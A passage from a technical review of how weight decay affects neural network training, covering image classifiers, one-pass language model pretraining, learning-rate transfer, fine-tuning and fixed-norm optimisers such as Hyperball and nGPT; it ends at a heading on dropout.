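D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay works by keeping SGD noisy. It stops the weights from growing without limit under cross-entropy, so with a large learning rate the training loss levels off above zero. Each example's gradient shrinks as its loss shrinks, so a loss that stays above zero maintains the differences between batch gradients that make SGD noisy.

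Their conjecture is that this persistent noise pushes the average network towards a low value of

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

Here L is the training loss, and σ measures how strongly the loss still responds to changes in the network's predictions. J is the Jacobian, which measures how much the outputs change when the weights change slightly. The last term favours smoother functions, meaning those with a smaller Jacobian. It disappears when σ reaches zero, which happens when the network fits all its training data with complete confidence. On this account, the Jacobian penalty is the useful one, and weight decay helps only by keeping σ above zero.

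Several measurements fit the conjecture. As ηλ increased on Tiny-ImageNet, the training loss and σ rose and the norm of the Jacobian fell steadily. The training loss also levelled off in a VGG network without batch normalisation, so the effect does not depend on exact scale invariance. When the weights of a scale-invariant network were held at norm 1 and only the learning rate varied, test error again had a minimum at an intermediate value, as expected if the noise matters and decay is only one way to control it.

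Other findings count against a simple version of this explanation. As ηλ increased past its best value, the Jacobian kept shrinking but test error rose, so a smaller Jacobian does not always mean better generalisation. When D'Angelo and colleagues let the network settle by lowering the learning rate instead of averaging its weights, the ranking reversed, and larger initial learning rates ended with larger Jacobians. They suggest that the lower rate changes the noise and therefore the solution. The derivation also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the loss is equally sensitive to every example's prediction, and they offer no proof.

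Their comparison of training runs ranging from one to 500 passes over CIFAR-5m, a dataset of CIFAR-like images, limits the scope of the conjecture. Weight decay still helped slightly with a single pass, where there was no generalisation gap to reduce, so that benefit must have come from better optimisation.

### Decay matters early in training

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found that weight decay matters most early in training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with λ = 0.0005 and data augmentation, and switched decay on or off at different times. If weight decay worked by changing which solution has the lowest penalised loss, it should matter most at the end of training.

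- With decay throughout, the test error was about 5%. Switching decay off after 100 epochs gave about the same error.
- Switching decay on only at epoch 50 raised the test error to about 7%, although the network then trained on the same penalised loss for the remaining 150 epochs.
- Applying decay for just 50 epochs raised accuracy by 1.92 points if those epochs came first, by 1.39 points if they began at epoch 25, and by 0.24 points if they began at epoch 50.

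The weights moved after each switch, so the optimiser was not stuck. The pattern also held for All-CNN, on CIFAR-100 and in networks without batch normalisation. Data augmentation, by contrast, helped about equally in any 50-epoch window.

Golatkar and colleagues conclude that a higher effective learning rate helps only during an early "critical period" of training. Networks with decay from epoch 50 to 100 had smaller weights than those with decay in the first 50 epochs, and so a higher effective learning rate for most of training, but they were less accurate. Across the runs, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the average effective learning rate in the first 100 epochs and 0.85 with the average in the last 100.

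"Early" may mean "while the learning rate is high". The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, to 22% of its starting value by epoch 50 and 5% by epoch 100, and each step of weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate. A schedule that cut the learning rate suddenly every 60 epochs gave similar results, but it also started high. Only one test, with a constant learning rate of 0.001, could have separated the two explanations, and it was inconclusive because the networks ended with almost twice the usual error.

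The same point may resolve a conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that a normalised network with decay eventually reaches an equilibrium that depends only on ηλ, not on its earlier training. They conjecture that this takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). In the ResNet-18 recipe, 1/(ηλ) at epoch 50 is about 92,000 steps, or about 9,200 if momentum of 0.9 speeds the process up tenfold. Even 9,200 steps is 23 epochs, by which time the learning rate has halved again. A network that begins decay at epoch 50 may therefore never reach equilibrium.

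### A theory of decay in SGD

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Weight Decay in Enhancing Nonconvex SGD*, studied decay without assuming scale invariance. They prove that their guarantee on how fast SGD reduces the gradient of the training loss does not improve with decay, and that it gets worse if decay is strong. But strong decay improves a bound on the gradient of the expected loss on new data. After the best number of steps for each case, the bound shrinks with the number of training examples n as n^(−1/6) with little or no decay, and as

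((1 − δ)n)^(−1/4)

with strong decay. Here δ is the largest alignment between the gradient and the weights during training, on a scale from 0 to 1. For scale-invariant weights δ is 0, the most favourable case. With 50,000 examples, leaving out constants, the two bounds are about 0.16 and 0.07.

We can infer little about ordinary training from the theorem. Its "strong" decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate (λ = 1), and this λ is 2,000 times the one in the image recipe. A small gradient on new data also does not guarantee a low test error, since a network can be at a flat point with a high loss.

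They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet at several decay strengths. Training loss fell fastest without decay and more slowly as decay got stronger. But test accuracy was higher with decay at every strength except the highest, 0.05, where VGG16 failed to train. Decay also slowed a sign-based optimiser but improved its test accuracy, and that optimiser still trained well at 0.05. In multi-pass image training, decay therefore seems to improve test accuracy rather than speed up training, whereas the AlexNet paper reported that it lowered training error.

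### Is weight decay ever an explicit regulariser?

In their abstract, D'Angelo and colleagues call weight decay "never useful" as an explicit regulariser, but in their conclusion they call it "seldom valuable". The weaker claim fits the evidence better.

The strong claim is close to a mathematical fact for scale-invariant layers, because the norm of their weights has no effect on the function, but it is less secure for the rest of the network. Van Laarhoven notes that in a normalised network a penalty can still constrain the scale of the last layer, which controls how confident the predictions are. This may be why weight decay alone halved the calibration error without improving accuracy in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100.

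The runs with equal norms and different test errors show that a small norm is not sufficient for good generalisation, but limiting the norm can still help. In ridge regression near the point where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, the L2 penalty cut the excess risk to about a sixth by damping the directions that mostly carry noise. Neither step size nor batch noise can explain this benefit, because the model has no normalisation layers and the benefit depends only on the final solution. Wei and colleagues' two-layer networks with large initial weights also generalised better with a penalty, which let them leave lazy training. D'Angelo and colleagues drew their conclusion from residual networks, VGG and language models, so these cases limit its scope without contradicting their experiments.

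In deep networks, weight decay may do more than change the step size. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger decay pushes weight matrices towards lower rank, and that networks with moderate decay can do better than networks with none. Too much decay made the norms collapse completely. Lower rank restricts the functions a network can compute, but the experiments do not establish that it caused the better results.

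In the ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues, weight decay lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy. Explicit regularisation could explain this, but so could a large learning rate combined with decay, which would also keep the training loss from vanishing. Repeating the runs with and without decay at several learning rates would help to separate the two explanations, since a plain norm penalty should still help when the learning rate is small and training is long enough for decay to act.

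## Weight decay in language models trained on one pass

Large language models usually see each training token about once, so weight decay has almost no generalisation gap to close. Developers have still used it since GPT-3, often with λ = 0.1. The GPT-3 developers credited it with "a small amount of regularization", but D'Angelo and colleagues doubt this, because a model that always trains on fresh text is already minimising its expected loss on new text. In one-pass training, weight decay seems to matter mainly because it changes the effective step size. It also affects how well the model learns from later training.

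### Lower training loss in GPT-2

D'Angelo and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The main runs took 50,000 steps, each on 256 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 billion tokens. That is 26 tokens per parameter, so the model was not overparameterised. The generalisation gap stayed close to zero throughout training, with or without weight decay, and did the same in a 774-million-parameter version.

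Even so, the final training loss was lower with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with no decay, and because there was no gap between training loss and loss on new text, the latter fell too. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen the same effect in their language models, where decay lowered the loss by about 0.02, though the benefit appeared only after about 80% of the steps. In the GPT-2 runs, an L2 penalty worked as well as AdamW's decay, and SGD with momentum showed a similar benefit, so the advantage is not specific to AdamW.

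To explain the late advantage, D'Angelo and colleagues borrow a bound for a linear model trained by SGD at a constant learning rate:

excess error ≲ (1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

Here w₀ is the starting point, w* the best solution, μ the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² a bound on the gradient noise. The first term is the distance still to cover, and the second is the error that noise adds. If ημ is 0.001, the first term falls to 37% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. Doubling η lowers that to 14% but doubles the noise term. Taking large steps first and small ones later therefore works best. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which raises the effective learning rate. Compared with a run without decay, the loss is higher while the steps are large and lower once the schedule shrinks them.

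For AdamW, the effective learning rate is roughly η/‖w‖, the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. D'Angelo and colleagues recorded this ratio in runs with weight decay, then trained without decay and adjusted η to match it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the run without decay reproduced the whole loss curve. When they instead matched η/‖w‖², the effective learning rate for plain SGD, training diverged almost at once.

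Decay is therefore not strictly necessary for the lower loss, but the schedule that replaces it has an unusual shape, which the researchers found by first training with decay. Most of the evidence comes from one small model, and the loss comparisons have no error bars.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Most developers train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps two or three significant decimal digits instead of about seven. The run with the matched effective learning rate used this format and diverged midway through training.

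Training can fail in the same way under an ordinary learning-rate schedule. With passages of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training and never recovered, although the researchers clipped the gradient norm. The same model trained stably in 32-bit arithmetic. Lowering the rate to 0.0006 also prevented the failure, but training was slower and ended at a higher loss. Weight decay allowed the higher rate and gave the lowest final loss.

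Low-precision training is the clearest case in which one-pass training needs weight decay for stability, but the need depends on the learning rate. Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters in mixed bfloat16 precision without weight decay, at learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.00025, and their loss was close to that of models with light decay. How low precision makes training diverge remains unclear. D'Angelo and colleagues observed that weights grew less at lower learning rates, so large weights are plausibly part of the cause.

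### Why ablations disagree about the size of the benefit

He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDecay*, found much larger gains. They trained Llama-style models on web text without repeating any of it, with either no decay or one of three decay strengths. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so a 10% higher perplexity means a loss about 0.1 higher. The table uses the best of the three strengths.

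| Optimiser | Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity without decay | Perplexity with decay | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 60 million | 1 billion | 33.23 | 32.39 | 0.026 |
| Adam | 135 million | 2 billion | 24.60 | 22.99 | 0.068 |
| Adam | 350 million | 6 billion | 18.62 | 16.74 | 0.106 |
| Adam | 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 16.11 | 14.66 | 0.094 |
| AdamW | 60 million | 1 billion | 32.73 | 31.95 | 0.024 |
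| AdamW | 135 million | 2 billion | 24.39 | 23.32 | 0.045 |

Chance does not explain these gains, since the perplexity of the 135-million-parameter model with Adam and decay had a standard deviation of at most 0.07 across six random seeds. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that any λ below 0.1 had little effect on the loss of their Llama-2 models.

The learning rate and the length of training account for much of the disagreement. If the learning rate stayed at its peak and no gradient opposed the decay, a weight would lose 63% of its value in the 60-million-parameter AdamW run (λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps and presumably the same learning rate of 0.001 as the Adam runs). In Han and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama-2 run (a learning rate of 0.0002 and about 19,000 steps), it would lose 32% at λ = 0.1 and only 4% at λ = 0.01. Decay that weak hardly has time to act, which is consistent with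 He and colleagues' finding that AdamW at λ = 0.01 improved the loss of both models by less than 0.005.

The Adam and AdamW rows probably test different techniques. The Adam runs used decay strengths from 0.000001 to 0.00001, about ten thousand times smaller than those in the AdamW runs. This suggests that the Adam runs used an L2 penalty, which Adam magnifies for weights with small gradients.

The tuning may also have favoured the model with weight decay. He and colleagues tried only three learning rates, spaced a factor of ten apart. The model without decay might do best at a rate between two of those, or with a different schedule. The GPT-2 experiment with the matched rate suggests that better tuning would close at least part of the gap.

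### How the best strength changes with data and batch size

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, treat the final weights as a running average of past updates, in which decay makes old updates fade. An update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. As a fraction of the whole run, this is

τ = B/(ηλD)

where D is the number of training tokens and B the number in each batch, so that D/B is the number of steps. At τ = 0.2, for example, the final weights mostly reflect the last fifth of training. The picture is only approximate, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced.

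They trained hundreds of models with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter and looked for the τ that gave the lowest loss. It was close to 1 at one token per parameter and fell roughly with the square root of that ratio:

best τ ≈ 1/√(D/N)

The two formulas, in which N is the number of parameters, give the best λ. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens, 14,300 steps and a learning rate of 0.0004, the best τ is about 0.22, which gives λ ≈ 0.8. With seven times as much data and the same batch size, λ falls to about 0.3. The rule also predicted the best τ for four runs left out of the fit, including one with a 3.3-billion-parameter model that took about 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest.

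Larger batches mean fewer steps, so each step needs more decay. In a 610-million-parameter model, the best decay coefficient λ rose in proportion to batch size from 63 to 2,016 sequences. Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes, but the gains were small. Compared with the default of 0.1, the best λ lowered the loss by 0.032 at the largest batch size and did not lower it at one moderate size. These comparisons do not show how well the model would train without weight decay.

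An earlier rule kept τ constant as the amount of data grew. The evidence for it came from image models trained with many passes over their data, so the rule may fail for language models trained on one pass.

### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

Tuning the learning rate η of a very large model by trial and error takes too much compute. Many developers instead find the best rate on a narrow model and scale it using the Maximal Update Parameterization (μP). Under Adam, μP divides the rate by m for the hidden layers of a model m times as wide. Several groups found that this works well only if the weight decay λ is also multiplied by m, which keeps ηλ constant.

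Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Weight Decay May Matter More than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*. μP assumes that the same relative change to the weights alters a wide layer's output more than a narrow layer's. This is true at the start of training, when the weights are random and barely line up with the inputs, while the updates are built from the inputs and line up with them closely. The ratio of the updates' alignment to the weights' alignment grows with the square root of the width, so a layer 16 times as wide needs relative updates a quarter as large.

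In Llama-style models, the assumption held only briefly before the ratio fell to about 1 at every width. This happened partly because the weights had become a sum of past updates. Batch size also contributes, because with about a million tokens per batch, the other tokens' contributions to an update far outweigh each token's own. Once the ratio is about 1, narrow and wide layers need relative updates of the same size.

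At equilibrium, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), so it depends on the weight decay λ as well as the learning rate η. Dividing η by 16 for a wider model without changing λ makes its relative updates a quarter as large as they should be. Multiplying λ by 16 restores them. In Kosson and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with this adjustment and badly without it.

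The lower learning rate still makes updates smaller until the weights reach their balance, so μP acts mostly as an extra warm-up. The researchers got most of its benefit without μP by adding an exponential warm-up, although this was slightly less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warm-up did not work.

Runs without decay fell between the good and bad cases. As in normalised image networks without decay, relative updates stop depending on the learning rate, which helps a learning rate transfer, but they also keep shrinking. Kosson and colleagues think this shrinking contributes to the worse loss of models without decay. Decay is useful here mainly because it makes training predictable, which saves compute on tuning.

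The balance between optimisation and generalisation was different for image classifiers. In wide ResNets trained on ImageNet, smaller relative changes gave the lowest training loss, but larger ones gave the lowest validation loss.

### Decay that helps later training

A language model's first training run, called pretraining, is usually followed by fine-tuning on particular tasks. Han and colleagues varied only the pretraining decay, then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks: six on step-by-step reasoning, five on language understanding and common sense, and one on safety. The table gives the pretraining λ that performed best at each stage. Fine-tuned performance is the average over the six reasoning tasks, and the last column gives the result of applying Bergsma and colleagues' rule to each model's settings.

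| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning | λ from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the default weight decay of 0.1 was too weak for either purpose. The rule gets the direction and rough size right, but it is off by a factor of four for the smallest model. Some of the experimental values are also coarse, because Han and colleagues tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 on the largest model and four strengths on the model with 140 tokens per parameter.

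The conflict between the two goals is clearest in that last model. Its pretraining loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet both stronger settings gave better results after fine-tuning. An engineer who chose λ by pretraining loss, as is common, would have picked the wrong model for fine-tuning. More decay is not always better, though, since pretraining itself went badly at λ = 10.

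The benefit persisted when other settings changed. Han and colleagues pretrained nine OLMo-2 models with three learning rates and three decay strengths, and at each learning rate, models pretrained with stronger decay performed better after fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned four pretrained models on two data sets with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and batch size, 216 runs in all, and found the same pattern.

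Weight decay during pretraining may reduce the pretrained model's own accuracy. Han and colleagues conclude that it does not seem to affect accuracy on five language benchmarks, and most of their figures fit this. But in the model with 140 tokens per parameter, accuracy fell from 61% at λ = 0.1 to 60% at λ = 0.3, the best strength for fine-tuning, and to 56% at λ = 1.0.

They offer three possible explanations. First, a linear classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the internal activations of models trained with stronger decay, so fine-tuning may have less left to learn. Second, decay lowered the rank of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. The rank roughly halved at λ = 1.0, while the matrices stayed almost full-rank at 0.1. Each of these matrices is a product of two weight matrices, so decay favours low rank for the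 same reason as in matrix factorisation.

The third explanation qualifies the premise that one-pass training has no generalisation gap. Han and colleagues ran finished models on their own training text again and found a lower loss than on new text. The gap shrank steadily as λ rose. The loss recorded during training cannot show this gap, because it is measured on each batch before the model learns from it. Weight decay reduced how much the models memorised of their training text, so it seems to act more like an ordinary regulariser than D'Angelo and colleagues suggest.

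Weight decay caused the differences in fine-tuned results in these experiments, since nothing else varied, but the three explanations for its effect rest on correlations. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether decay also benefits much larger models or models whose later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Decaying only some of the parameters

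Engineers can also decay some parameters more than others. AlphaDecay (He et al.) gives each weight matrix its own decay strength, recalculated every 500 steps from the spread of the matrix's singular values. It tends to decay attention matrices less than feed-forward matrices. With AdamW, the 135-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 22.66, compared with 23.32 under uniform decay. This lowered the loss by 0.029, in addition to the 0.045 reduction from uniform decay.

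Normalisation layers have parameters called gains that rescale their output. In D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, decaying the gains as well made no difference at λ = 0.1 but worsened results at 0.3.

The developers of OLMo 2 decay the gains but exempt the embedding matrix, which holds one vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary, because decaying it had made training less stable. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) trained small networks of the same design with all four combinations of decaying or exempting the gains and the embedding matrix, three times each. The table shows the loss on held-out text.

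| | Gains not decayed | Gains decayed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table not decayed | 4.354 | 4.302 |
| Embedding table decayed | 4.393 | 4.359 |

Decaying the gains lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.05, and decaying the embedding table raised it by 0.04 to 0.06. The OLMo 2 choice therefore gave the lowest pretraining loss of the four.

Training the embedding table without weight decay made a later task harder, though. To measure how well a model can adapt to a new vocabulary, researchers replace its embedding table with random numbers and train a new one. In the public OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, a version from step 300,000 had a loss 0.22 higher than one from step 40,000 after the same brief training. Without decay, the table's weights had grown to 2.25 times their earlier size, and the replacement table has the same scale. Each step at a fixed learning rate is then smaller relative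 to the weights, as in a normalised layer without decay.

The rest of the network had also come to rely on the statistics of the old table. When Nakatsuka and Kubo scaled the learning rate to the table's size and filled the new table with reshuffled rows from the old one, the older versions relearned faster than the younger one. With the best learning rate for each version, they were about equal. The lag therefore came mostly from how the researchers set up the new table, not from a lost ability to learn. In the small networks, the part of the lag due to step size was 0.14 to 0.23 with an undecayed table and at most 0.02 with a decayed one.

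The comparison of pretraining losses may not carry over to full-size models. The small networks trained on 90 million tokens, fewer than the 103 million parameters in their input and output embedding tables, and their loss was still falling when training stopped.

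## Fixing the weight norm instead of decaying it

If weight decay helps language models mainly by controlling the size of the weights relative to the optimiser's step, a method that sets this ratio directly should make decay redundant. Kosson and colleagues had shown this for two small image networks. Since 2024, several teams have built language-model optimisers that omit decay and instead hold the size of the weights constant or limit its growth. They judge the results mostly by the loss after pretraining on large text corpora. Their work therefore shows how these optimisers affect the best result and the speed and stability of training, but it is little evidence on whether a model needs decay to generalise at all.

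### A fixed-norm update in full

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) present Hyperball, a wrapper around an existing optimiser such as Adam. The norm of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each weight matrix W, one training step goes as follows:

1. The base optimiser computes its update u from the gradient.
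2. Hyperball divides u by its norm, so that only its direction remains.
3. It moves the weights against that direction by a distance ηR, where R is the norm that W had at the start of training.
4. It rescales the result to norm R.

In one line:

W ← R × (W − ηR·u/‖u‖) / ‖W − ηR·u/‖u‖‖

Suppose W is (3, 4), so R is 5, the learning rate η is 0.1 and u points along (8, −6). The normalised update is (0.8, −0.6), and the weights move by ηR = 0.5 to (2.6, 4.3). That vector has norm 5.025, so rescaling it to norm 5 gives about (2.587, 4.279). The weights have turned by about 0.1 radians, equal to the learning rate, and a u ten times as long would have given the same result. With weight decay, the turn per step depends on both η and the decay coefficient λ, and settles only after many steps.

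Adding weight decay to this update changes almost nothing. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that decay has no first-order effect when the weights are rescaled to a fixed norm after each step. Decay shrinks W before the step, and the rescaling undoes the shrinkage. The only remaining effect is to raise the learning rate from η to η/(1 − ηλ), an increase of 1% if both η and λ are 0.1. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a model with 330 million parameters trained on 8.9 billion tokens. With four fixed-norm optimisers at three learning rates each, a decay of 0.1 changed the validation loss by at most 0.001.

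Wen and colleagues constrain only the attention and feed-forward matrices. They train the embeddings and the gains of the normalisation layers with Adam, because the size of those parameters can carry information. The constraint need not limit what the network can compute. If a normalisation layer with a learnable gain comes before a matrix, doubling the gain has the same effect as doubling the matrix. Fixing the norm is therefore not capacity control in the classical sense.

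### The normalised transformer

Ilya Loshchilov and colleagues introduced the normalised transformer, or nGPT, in 2024. After every training step, nGPT rescales the rows or columns of each weight matrix to length 1. Each attention or feed-forward block computes a new activation vector. The network moves the current activations part of the way towards it by a learned amount, then rescales the result to length 1. Dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, a range too narrow for confident predictions, so the network also learns scales for its outputs. nGPT has no weight decay and none of the usual normalisation layers.

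*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) applied the design to six mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models had 1 to 30 billion total parameters and trained on 88 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The baselines had the same architecture without the normalised design and trained with AdamW at weight decay λ = 0.1. At every size, nGPT's final validation loss was 0.034 to 0.055 lower. The largest model reached the baseline's loss with about half the tokens, with an overhead of about 6%.

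This comparison shows that large models train well without weight decay, but not how much of the gain comes from fixing the norm. Loshchilov and Ginsburg used the baseline developers' settings without retuning them. The normalised models also had a different learning-rate schedule, a modified version of Adam and several changes to how gradients flow, and the researchers did not attempt a full ablation. They tested the modified Adam separately on models of up to 7 billion parameters, where it needed 15 to 20% fewer tokens.

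Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, tried to separate the effects of nGPT's architecture from those of its optimiser. nGPT beat their ordinary architecture, but nGPT's architecture did better still with their own optimiser, which fixes the norm of each matrix and learns a separate scale for every row and column. On an ordinary model with 181 million parameters and 25 billion training tokens, fixing the norm improved on both AdamW and Muon with decay, and learning the scales lowered the loss further. Fixing the norm of each row, each column or the whole matrix gave almost the same results. They swept the learning rate for every method but kept the baselines' decay at 0.1, so tuning the decay might have closed part of the gap.

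### Hyperball against weight decay

Most tests of Hyperball use Muon as the base optimiser. Muon takes the running average of a matrix's gradients and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction it covers. MuonW is Muon with weight decay, and MuonH is Muon with Hyperball.

Wen and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. AdamW would have needed about 10% more tokens to match MuonW, which uses weight decay, and 20 to 30% more to match MuonH, which fixes the weight norm. MuonW would therefore have needed about 9 to 18% more tokens to match MuonH. The researchers took the weight-decay settings from their earlier comparison of optimisers. In a separate test on a model with 130 million parameters, they swept the learning rate at each budget from 1 to 128 billion tokens, and MuonH had the lower loss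 throughout.

Their other results are less clear. On a public benchmark that counts the steps a small model needs to reach a target loss, MuonH and a tuned MuonW both took 3,325 steps. With Adam as the base optimiser, Hyperball took 4,875 steps and AdamW took 5,625. An 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss 0.04 lower under MuonH than under AdamW, but the two runs differed in both base optimiser and norm control, and the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. In their acknowledgements, they describe the work as, to some extent, "a proof of concept" that optimisers can work without weight decay.

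### Comparisons with a tuned baseline

The advantage of a fixed norm shrinks when researchers tune the weight-decay baseline carefully. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (*HyperTransfer*, 2026) tuned Muon and MuonH separately on a small GPT-2 model, and Ren and colleagues searched over Muon's learning rate and decay strength together. The table gives the validation losses.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Tuning of the Muon baseline | Muon with decay | MuonH |
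|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 208 million | 10.4 billion | 25 combinations of η and λ | 2.479 | 2.475 |
| Yuan and colleagues, learning rate falling to zero | 124 million | 3 billion | η only, λ = 0.1 | 3.217 | 3.212 |
| Yuan and colleagues, learning rate falling to 10% of its peak | 124 million | 3 billion | η only, λ = 0.1 | 3.238 | 3.238 |

An and colleagues found gaps of similar size with five random seeds per model and 40 training tokens per parameter. MuonH lowered perplexity from 20.72 to 20.55 at 240 million parameters and from 12.99 to 12.92 at 1.2 billion, which are reductions in loss of 0.008 and 0.005. Perplexity varied by about 0.01 or less between seeds, so the gain is real but small. A fixed norm thus matches or slightly beats tuned decay and has one fewer setting to tune.

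The rules for choosing the learning rate can bring larger gains. Ren and colleagues tuned each method once at 208 million parameters and then scaled the models up to 3.8 billion. With their rules for adjusting the learning rate to depth and data, the fixed-norm optimiser MuonH needed 1.58 times less compute than Muon to reach the same loss at the largest size. Without these rules, MuonH needed more compute than Muon. Wen and colleagues had reported that one learning rate suits Hyperball models of any depth. Ren and colleagues dispute this because the best rate in their runs halved, from 0.016 to 0.008, between 8 and 24 layers.

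Yuan and colleagues explain why the two approaches end so close together. They prove that, in a scale-invariant network, Muon and MuonH produce identical loss curves if their effective learning rates and momentum match. When they made each optimiser copy the other's curve, the final losses were within about 0.0003 of the targets. Their runs also showed that giving both optimisers the same learning-rate schedule is not an entirely fair comparison. When both schedules ended at 10% of the peak learning rate, Muon's effective rate had fallen to 4.7% of its peak on average, because its weight norm changed too.

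Lowering MuonH's final rate to the same 4.7% improved its loss from 3.238 to 3.221. Muon also reached 3.221 when it followed that run's effective rates. However, this ordinary network is not fully scale-invariant, and the Muon run computed its gradients at weights rescaled to the fixed norm, so it still depended partly on the norm constraint. The exact result holds only for the scale-invariant version of the network.

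### How strict the constraint has to be

The value at which the norm is fixed seems to matter little. When An and colleagues multiplied the fixed norm of a 600-million-parameter model by factors from 1 to 5, perplexity stayed between 15.30 and 15.33. The update step grows in proportion to the norm, so the weights change direction just as fast at every size.

The norm need not stay constant either. Muon's update can point partly along the existing weights, which lets their norm grow in proportion to the number of steps in the worst case. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, remove only that part of the update:

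O − (W·O / W·W)W

Here O is Muon's update. In Prieto and colleagues' grokking experiments, ⊥Grad likewise removes the component of the gradient parallel to the weights. The weight norm still grows, but at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

Glentis and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on 10.5 billion tokens of web text, and tuned both the learning rate and the decay strength. Muon without any norm control reached a perplexity of 22.49 at best, and MuonW reached 21.98, a loss about 0.023 lower. Plain Muon did not catch up even with a learning rate 16 times higher, because its weights grew almost in proportion and cancelled the larger steps. MuonH did better than MuonW, and MuonGS, which slows the growth of the weights without decaying them or fixing their norm, did best. In longer runs, MuonH would have needed up to about 15% more tokens to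 match MuonGS.

A strict constraint has a clearer advantage in low precision. An and colleagues stored the weights, gradients and optimiser state in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit numbers. Muon's validation loss rose by 1.15 at 240 million parameters and by 0.94 at 600 million. With their own optimiser, which also fixes the norm of each whole matrix, the loss rose by only 0.017 and 0.024. Bfloat16 always rounds away a change smaller than 1/510 of a weight, and it can round away a change of up to 1/256. Weight decay shrinks a weight by far less than 1/510 in one step, so it never takes effect. The weights then grow until much of the optimiser's own update rounds away too.

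### What the constraint replaces

These experiments suggest that language models perform best when the size of the weights is controlled relative to the update step, and that weight decay is only one way to do this. Plain Muon did worse than every controlled version, and methods that controlled the weights without decay matched or beat tuned decay.

A hard norm constraint is nevertheless an explicit intervention that an engineer can add or remove, just like weight decay. The rescaling also shrinks the weights. It multiplied them by 0.995 in the worked example, and Yuan and colleagues describe this as an implicit weight decay whose strength changes from step to step. If the update is at right angles to the weights, they shrink by a fraction of about η²/2, where η is the learning rate. With a Hyperball learning rate of 0.01, that is 0.005% per step, the same as AdamW's weight decay with a learning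 rate of 0.0005 and λ = 0.1. The constraint is meant to improve optimisation rather than reduce overfitting, so it is not an explicit regulariser in the usual sense. However, its success is not evidence that networks train best with nothing added.

Some of these runs kept ordinary decay for other parameters. Yuan and colleagues trained everything outside the main weight matrices with AdamW at λ = 0.1, and Glentis and colleagues used 0.001. Models with equal pretraining loss may also respond differently to later training. Han and colleagues' models often did better after fine-tuning if pretraining had used stronger decay, and fixing the norm removes decay strength as a setting to adjust.

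The largest gap in the evidence is in repeated-data training, where weight decay may have to limit memorisation as well as control the step. Wen and colleagues' "overtrained" test of a 130-million-parameter model used up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter, which is the opposite of overparameterisation. The largest nGPT model trained for 1 trillion tokens on a corpus of about 500 billion unique tokens, so it trained on most of them at least twice. Its advantage over the AdamW baseline was 0.058 in training loss but only 0.036 in validation loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which trained on 310 billion tokens, the two advantages were almost equal, at 0.040 and 0.037. Less of the gain carried over to new text once tokens repeated, as would happen if the fixed norm did little to prevent memorisation. This evidence is weak, because the training and validation texts came from different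 sources and the larger model made only about two passes over its data.

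## How dropout regularises, and when it costs accuracy

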